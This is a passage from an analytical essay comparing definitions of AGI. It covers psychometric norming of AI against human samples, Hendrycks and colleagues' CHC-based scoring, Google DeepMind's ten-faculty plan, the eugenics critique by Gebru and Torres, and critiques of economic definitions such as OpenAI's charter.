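The model lets evaluators compare results from different tests. If two systems each get 60% right, one on questions of difficulty −1 and the other on questions of difficulty 1, their estimated abilities would be about −0.6 and 1.4. If adults' abilities averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the first system would be below the 30th percentile and the second above the 90th. The model would also make it easier to add tasks to a "living benchmark", because evaluators could estimate a new question's difficulty from a modest number of people who also answered some old ones.

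All of this requires questions to have the same order of difficulty for machines as for people, and often they don't. If a system solves half of a set of olympiad problems of difficulty 3, its ability is also 3, and the model predicts that it will fail an elementary question of difficulty −3 only about once in 400 attempts.

Real models fail elementary questions more often than such predictions suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions, their average fell to 85.8%. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these figures overstate how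 often models fail simple questions in general. The same generation of models has also helped prove major mathematical theorems, and a single number for ability can't describe both results.

Ten separate scores help because they would separate visual perception, where 73% of the wrong answers occurred, from reasoning. Questions within each faculty would still need to rank in a similar order of difficulty for people and machines.

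Other groups are building related tools using only AI systems' results. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models. In Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, entrants predicted whether a given AI system had answered a given question correctly, which the Rasch formula also predicts. Neither tool is designed to show where a model would rank among people.

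### From skilled adults to educated adults

Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. They want to capture the full range of human ability, but also to measure knowledge and skills that people usually develop through schooling and master fully only as adults. They would still have to choose which country or countries the sample should represent.

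This group replaces the "skilled adults" of the 2023 levels, which changes what it means to be above the median. The change makes little difference to reading comprehension, since nearly everyone in the new group can read, but the ten faculties also include writing code and knowing about law, finance and medicine. To be above the median at programming under the 2023 levels, a system has to be better than half of the people who can program, whereas now it only has to be better than half of educated adults, most of whom can't. If one in twenty can, a system that writes any working program is at about the 95th percentile, even if every professional programmer is better.

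The new standard is stricter about breadth, since its second profile requires a system to reach the median on all ten faculties, while a Competent system has to reach it only on most tasks. A Competent system could therefore miss the second profile because of poor attention. A system could also fit the second profile without being as good as the median specialist at anything.

The broader group suits general abilities, because there is no obvious set of "skilled" adults for attention or learning. It suits professional knowledge much less well, and people who hear that a system is "above the human median" in medicine may assume that the humans were doctors.

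### Has anyone tested people?

As of early December 2026, Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published human results for the ten faculties. In Burnell and colleagues' example profiles, both the people and the AI systems are hypothetical.

The day after the paper's date, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, launched a contest to build some of the missing tests. The announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), offered $200,000 for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps in existing tests. Entrants had a month and could try their tests on a range of leading AI models, but the announcement doesn't mention trying them on people.

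Some tests don't need a human sample. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, describes a test of executive functions that scores models against a computed optimum. This scoring is criterion-referenced, so it doesn't show how many people would outperform a model.

Half of the prize money was for four grand prizes of $25,000. According to an opinion article, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, critics called one winning entry "blatant AI slop". An entry written by AI could still contain a good test, so this criticism isn't much evidence against it. Trying the test on people would better show whether it measures what its makers intended.

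Researchers have collected human data for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles and a predecessor of the test on which Astra scored 99.9%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a human study established that people without training can solve every task. The leaderboard therefore lists a human panel at 100%, but the post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the figure should be about 53%. The same people can produce figures this far apart, since if three people each solve a different one of three puzzles, the panel has solved 100% of them and the average member 33%. Calculating a percentile requires data on how scores vary from person to person, which neither figure provides.

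### How *A Definition of AGI* works

*A Definition of AGI*, published five months before Google DeepMind's plan, used psychometrics more directly by starting from an existing model of human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to at least match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. They base their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, and one co-author, Kevin McGrew, is a psychologist whose papers on the model they cite.

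Psychologists built the model by applying factor analysis to test results collected over more than a century. Factor analysis finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The model has three layers: many narrow abilities, such as memorizing pairs of words, at the bottom; broad abilities, such as working memory, in the middle; and general intelligence at the top. *AI Evaluation* (2014) had already noted that the usual topics of AI textbooks, such as reasoning, learning and perception, correspond roughly to some of the model's abilities.

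Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains based on the broad abilities. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, list six physical or sensory abilities that they left out. Each domain is worth ten points:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
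| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain's points are split among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction (2 points), understanding other people's beliefs (2) and planning (1). It got two of the four points for induction and did not get the single point for adapting to unstated rules.

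A grader awards points for what the AI can do and doesn't compare it with anyone, so the total isn't a percentile. GPT-5's 57% means it earned 57 of the 100 available points, not that it has 57% of a person's intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area they test. A typical graduate would score lower. Their sample questions include a calculus problem, the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. A good lawyer who had forgotten calculus and couldn't keep a beat would lose up to three points, and so fall short of the standard for AGI. Finding out how far short well-educated adults usually fall would require testing a sample of them.

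The total also depends on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth, but acknowledge other weights could be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74%. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to store new memories.

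Graders score models by hand, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as an advantage because anyone can apply the definition using the best tests available at the time. They expect different graders to give different scores. A psychometrician would want to know how much the graders disagree, because a five-point gap between two models means little if two graders often differ by ten.

Aguilera Briones rates Hendrycks and colleagues' definition highly for its comparison group, which the review describes as "benchmarked against population norms". That rating seems too generous, because the definition specifies a kind of person but doesn't rank AI systems against a sample of such people. The review makes a sounder point when it criticizes Hendrycks and colleagues for not saying whether an AI qualifies if it can do the tasks only when someone prompts it.

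The scores are also old. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there don't appear to be official scores for later models. Newer systems would probably do better at reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues count puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2 as reasoning, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the best contest score on those puzzles rose from 24% to 91% in a year. But full marks for reasoning would raise GPT-5's total only from 57% to 60%. The three memory domains account for 22 of its 43 missing points, so a new score would depend much more on progress in memory.

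### Do human abilities fit machines?

Factor analysis shows how people differ from one another, and machines may differ in other ways. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model separates working memory from long-term memory because some people are good at one and not the other. A chatbot without long-term memory can partly compensate by keeping a very long record of earlier conversations in its working memory. It is not obvious that it should lose points for doing this if it remembers what the user needs.

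Hendrycks and colleagues reply that such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", hide weaknesses. Rereading a long record takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. They also argue that web searches can make up for unreliable recall but don't give a system memories of its own experience.

Burnell and colleagues avoid much of the problem by judging what a system accomplishes rather than how. They don't divide memory into short-term and long-term, because the division may be specific to human brains. They would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so software that kept searchable notes might do well on a memory test. They admit that including tools causes difficulties. If a system looks up a historical date online, the test measures its ability to search rather than what it knows.

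Their approach seems better for predicting what a system can do for its users, while the one Hendrycks and colleagues use seems better for identifying what developers still need to improve. The two approaches would sometimes give different results for the same system.

Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of the broad human abilities and give it a tenth of the score. Burnell and colleagues instead measure it separately, because an AI's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection. Measuring it separately is better, since otherwise a company could raise a model's score by buying faster chips.

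Machines also have abilities that a model of human abilities omits. They can take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, and some perceive the world through lidar, which measures distances with lasers. For text, Burnell and colleagues propose that an AGI should understand a passage at least as well as a person who reads it. They call their list of abilities a starting point and expect to revise it.

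It is also uncertain whether these scores predict how well a machine will do real work. Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to expect that they will, since a system that can't plan should struggle with long projects, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate the connection. Until then, they recommend also testing systems on real work, and cite GDPval as an example of such a test. Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer their score as a direct predictor of automation.

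### How much of norming each proposal includes

| Step | *A Definition of AGI* | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model | A new list based on several sciences |
| Population | Well-educated adults, as a standard to reach | Adults with at least an upper secondary education |
| Sample | None | Planned |
| Items | Task descriptions and examples, but no fixed test | Private tests planned, some still to be built |
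| Conditions | Mostly up to the grader | The same for people and AI, once testing starts |
| Conversion | Points out of 100 | Percentage of the sample outperformed, once there is a sample |
| Reliability | Not reported | Estimates of uncertainty planned |

*A Definition of AGI* takes its content from psychometrics but neither uses nor proposes norming. Its scores are criterion-referenced, so they don't need a norm group, although testing some well-educated adults would show whether 100% is a fair standard for them. Burnell and colleagues have planned nearly every step of a standard norming procedure, and so far they have chosen the abilities and the population. Testing the sample is the expensive part, but the WAIS-5 needed only about 2,000 people, and Google could easily afford to test that many.

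## Does the charge of eugenic ancestry apply to these definitions?

Ranking a machine against a sample of people requires ranking the people too, and ranking people by intelligence has an ugly history. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists used test scores to argue that "unfit" people should not have children, and many American states sterilized people on such grounds. Some critics believe that the pursuit of AGI has its roots in that movement. Their charge hardly applies to the charter definition or the profit clause, and it applies somewhat better to the percentile schemes, but mainly as a claim about where percentiles came from.

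### What Gebru and Torres argue

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of the charge in the journal First Monday in April 2024. In their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they ask why people in AI so often treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal, and argue that the values motivating much of this pursuit are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They also argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices persist.

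Their history covers seven movements, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a summary of the paper, starts with Francis Galton, who argued in 1869 that people inherit their abilities and that selective marriage could produce a "highly-gifted race of men". The biologist Julian Huxley, soon to be president of the British Eugenics Society, gave transhumanism its name in 1957. Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, wanted "transhuman AGI". Shane Legg suggested the book's title and later co-founded DeepMind. Peter Thiel provided early funding for DeepMind and also paid for much of MIRI's early work.

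Intelligence testing recurs in this history. Galton wrote a novel about a utopia where people had to pass psychometric tests before having children. More recently, Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal metric that deducted points from candidates with an average IQ.

Gebru and Torres cite four definitions of AGI, none of which mentions an intelligence test. One is the definition in OpenAI's charter. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin describe a program that solves many kinds of problems and has its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". Peter Voss, an AI developer, requires the cognitive abilities of a "smart, well-educated human". The textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig refer to a universal algorithm for learning and acting.

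Gebru and Torres use these definitions mainly to argue that AGI is too vague to test for safety, since engineers need to know what a system is for before they can check that it works. That objection does not depend on any link to eugenics. It also has little bearing on the profit clause, which became public eight months after their paper.

### The "Sparks of AGI" episode

A more direct link between AGI and IQ research appeared in March 2023, when Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They claimed that GPT-4's performance in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields showed the first signs of AGI. For a definition of intelligence, they cited a 1994 Wall Street Journal statement signed by 52 researchers. It described intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning and learning quickly.

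The psychologist Linda Gottfredson had written the statement during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributed differences in average IQ between racial groups largely to genetics. Of the 131 researchers invited to sign, 48 explicitly refused. The statement also claimed that differences in people's IQs are due more to genes than to environment.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna told Bubeck about the statement's background. They say in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst* that Bubeck and his co-authors quickly deleted the citation and the definition. The paper kept its title and its claim about GPT-4.

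Bender and Hanna think the deletion didn't fix the real problem, because they regard the idea of measurable general intelligence as "race science all the way down". The deleted definition, though, was a list of abilities with no reference to race or heredity, and someone could judge GPT-4's answers to legal or medical questions without it. The episode shows that AI researchers can adopt a definition without checking where it came from, but not that their conclusions depended on its writers' beliefs.

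### Descent, assumptions and harms

Applied to a definition of AGI, the charge combines three claims:

1. **Descent:** the definition comes historically from eugenics.
2. **Shared assumptions:** it treats intelligence as one scale and ranks people on it.
3. **Similar harms:** its use hurts the kinds of people whom eugenicists hurt.

Descent doesn't establish the other two. Galton introduced the word "percentile" in 1885, two years after coining "eugenics", but using percentiles doesn't make pediatricians eugenicists. A tool without eugenic origins can also be put to eugenic use. Alfred Binet designed his intelligence test to identify French schoolchildren who needed extra help, and American eugenicists then used versions of it to label people "feeble-minded".

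Critics need evidence from a definition's wording, or from how people apply it, to show that it shares assumptions with eugenics. To show harm, they need evidence that an organization's use of the definition hurt people in ways that another definition would not have.

Critics of Gebru and Torres have mostly attacked the claim of descent. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label for the seven movements tells us anything. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and two colleagues, who share many of Gebru and Torres's concerns, warn in *Unsocial Intelligence* that critics of AGI, including these two, risk treating it as more uniform than it is. The definitions do differ a great deal on all of this:

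| Definition | Link to eugenics or the seven movements | What it puts on a scale | Ranking of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter definition | Some of OpenAI's funders, and some earlier definitions like it | Work | None |
| Profit clause | None, apart from OpenAI's own | Dollars | None |
| Levels of AGI | Legg, and Galton's percentiles | Performance on each task | On each task, never overall |
| *A Definition of AGI* | One of the psychologists behind its model of abilities | A machine's total out of 100 | None |
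| Burnell and colleagues' plan | Legg, and Galton's percentiles | Performance on each of ten faculties | On each faculty, once testing starts |

### The charter and the profit clause

The charter definition has connections to the seven movements that its wording doesn't show. Thiel and Elon Musk were among those who pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism, later gave $30 million. Nick Bostrom, whose survey with Müller asked when machines could carry out "most human professions", had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. MIRI, which adopted Nilsson's employment test as a provisional definition of AGI, began as the Singularity Institute.

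These connections make some influence plausible, although long before any of these organizations existed, Herbert Simon was predicting that machines would do people's work. But the connections don't put a ranking of people into OpenAI's definition. If everyone were equally good at every job, OpenAI could still ask whether a machine outperformed people at most economically valuable work. The question would be easier to answer, because it wouldn't matter which people the machine had to beat.

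The threshold in the profit clause came from what OpenAI had promised its investors. The clause doesn't involve human ability, so the claim about shared assumptions doesn't apply to it.

### What follows from using percentiles?

Levels of AGI fails the same check because its scheme depends on differences between people. If all translators were equally good, a system would beat either none or all of them, and the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles would mark the same performance.

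Levels of AGI ranks people only on separate tasks, as marathon results do for running, and has no theory of why some people do better. It makes none of the much stronger assumptions that eugenicists needed: that differences in ability add up to one overall rank, that people mostly inherit that rank, and that it should decide who has children.

Burnell and colleagues' plan comes closer, because the same people would take tests of all ten faculties. Suppose Ana is at the 80th percentile for memory and the 40th for attention, while Ben is at the 40th for memory and the 80th for attention. Their profiles don't show who is more intelligent, but anyone who counted memory twice would put Ana ahead. Because the sample is supposed to be demographically representative, someone could also use the data to compare the average scores of ethnic groups, as *The Bell Curve* did with IQ scores. Google DeepMind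 could make this much harder by publishing only the distribution for the whole sample, which is all it needs to compare machines with people.

A different worry is that the plan includes only adults with at least an upper secondary education. In a headline announcing that AI had passed "the human median", the word "human" would exclude everyone who left school early.

*A Definition of AGI* has the most direct eugenic ancestry. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which is partly named after Raymond Cattell, who campaigned for eugenics in the 1930s and warned that Britain's intelligence was declining because less intelligent families had more children. The definition adopts none of his conclusions. It adds the scores into a single number, but only for machines. On a podcast in December 2025, Hanna and Bender presented it as a successor to "Sparks", but the criticism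 Bender repeated there, that AGI is "unscoped technology", was again an objection to vagueness.

The assumption of a single scale is easier to find in other AI research. Psychologists infer a general factor, *g*, from people's tendency to do well, or badly, on many different tests. *Unsocial Intelligence* criticizes a 2021 study by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues for looking for an equivalent of *g* in machines while taking for granted that *g* explains human performance. The study used factor analysis, which can't show why scores rise and fall together. Children who are good at vocabulary may also be good at arithmetic because of a common mental ability, or because they go to better schools. Some AI models may do better on every test because their developers used more computing power.

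None of the companies' definitions calculates a *g* for machines, and the idea of general intelligence doesn't require one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and says that any reduction of this ability to a single quantity would be arbitrary. This definition is a counterexample to Bender and Hanna's claim that all discussion of intelligence rests on ranking.

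### Have the definitions caused similar harms?

Gebru and Torres describe real harms from the AI industry, but most of these harms have little to do with how anyone defines AGI. Globaia repeats their example of Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters. A company with no interest in AGI could have treated these workers the same way, and companies that moderate social media have faced similar complaints.

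Lesan AI, a startup that translates Ethiopian languages, is a better example. Its chief technology officer reported that investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although large models performed poorly in those languages. A system could have this weakness and still meet a definition that requires success at only "most" tasks. If the tasks are also weighted by pay, the weakness barely affects the total, because translation between Amharic and Tigrinya earns very little compared with American legal work. Nobody has shown that the investors relied on a definition of AGI, but the case shows how such a definition could overlook people who speak these languages.

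### Letting markets decide which abilities count

*Unsocial Intelligence* makes a criticism that fits the economic definitions much better than the charge of eugenic ancestry does. It calls intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that the word both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. People who call a machine intelligent say what it can do and imply that those abilities are worth having. Anyone who defines AGI must therefore choose which abilities matter, and a definition based on economic value leaves that choice to people with money to spend.

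Suppose a laboratory can train its system either to draft bond prospectuses, for which banks pay $50 million a year, or to help people practice speaking after a stroke. Spouses and children do most of that speech practice unpaid. Only drafting prospectuses brings the system closer to a threshold based on pay, even if helping stroke patients would improve far more lives. The same goes for anything that mainly helps retired people, children, or disabled people who can't work.

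The economic definitions come closest to eugenics in their focus on economic value, which has nothing to do with IQ. Eugenicists often described disabled people as a burden on taxpayers, and so judged them by what they produced and cost. The charter definition puts a value on work rather than on people, and using it doesn't require believing that a person without a job is worthless. But if it guides research, people without jobs have less influence over what AI learns to do.

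Blili-Hamelin and a larger group of researchers develop the point in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They use OpenAI's charter definition as an example of a "goal lottery", in which incentives or luck lead researchers to adopt a goal that lacks scientific or social merit. They discuss the profit clause as a problem of exclusion, because two companies privately agreed on a definition of AGI even though it is supposed to affect everyone. They doubt that emphasizing profit will produce the most useful technology, especially for minorities.

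The objection to secrecy is convincing, but there is less evidence for the claim that the economic definition guides OpenAI's engineering. The profit clause determined when Microsoft would lose certain rights, and there are no reports that engineers used it as a target. GDPval is better evidence for the claim, because OpenAI chose the occupations in it partly by total pay, and GDPval's lead author called such measurements a way to track progress toward AGI. LifeVal includes unpaid household tasks, which suggests that OpenAI's interests are now broader than its definition.

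### Can a definition track work without endorsing the market?

A defender of economic definitions can reply that measuring something doesn't mean approving of it. Unemployment statistics measure the labor market, so they leave out people who care for their parents full time, but statisticians needn't think such care is worthless. Likewise, a government that wants to know when AI will disrupt employment has good reason to look at paid jobs, whatever it thinks of the wages.

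Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic who used to work at OpenAI, has proposed a test that fits this reply. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI passes the "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would call it "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI. The term describes an effect on the economy without implying that the best-paid abilities are the most intelligent.

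The reply works well for forecasters but less well for companies that build AI. *Unsocial Intelligence* uses the example of university rankings to point out that a statistic can change what it measures once institutions organize themselves around it. The charter definition is part of a mission statement, so it describes what OpenAI hopes to build as well as what it expects to happen.

One remedy would be to give other people a say in the definition. Aguilera Briones proposes asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system has met it and who can revise it. For the charter definition, the answer to nearly all of these questions is OpenAI. *Unsocial Intelligence* recommends involving the people whom AI will affect. It mentions citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people debates a public issue, as one way democracies already do this.

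An assembly could change the result. In the earlier example of an economy with care workers, clerks and managers, System A outperformed people at 67% of the work by value, even after counting 20 unpaid carers at a care worker's wage of $30,000. If an assembly valued a year of care the same as a year of clerical work, at $60,000, the 80 paid and unpaid carers would account for $4.8 million. That equals the total for clerks and managers, so System A's share would fall to half, and it would no longer outperform people at "most" of the work.

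*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* concludes that better definitions would not be enough, because "AGI" attracts hype however carefully someone defines it. It recommends many specific goals instead of one general one. For anyone who still wants a single goal, it suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal takes account of people outside paid work, but it would be even harder to measure than economically valuable work.
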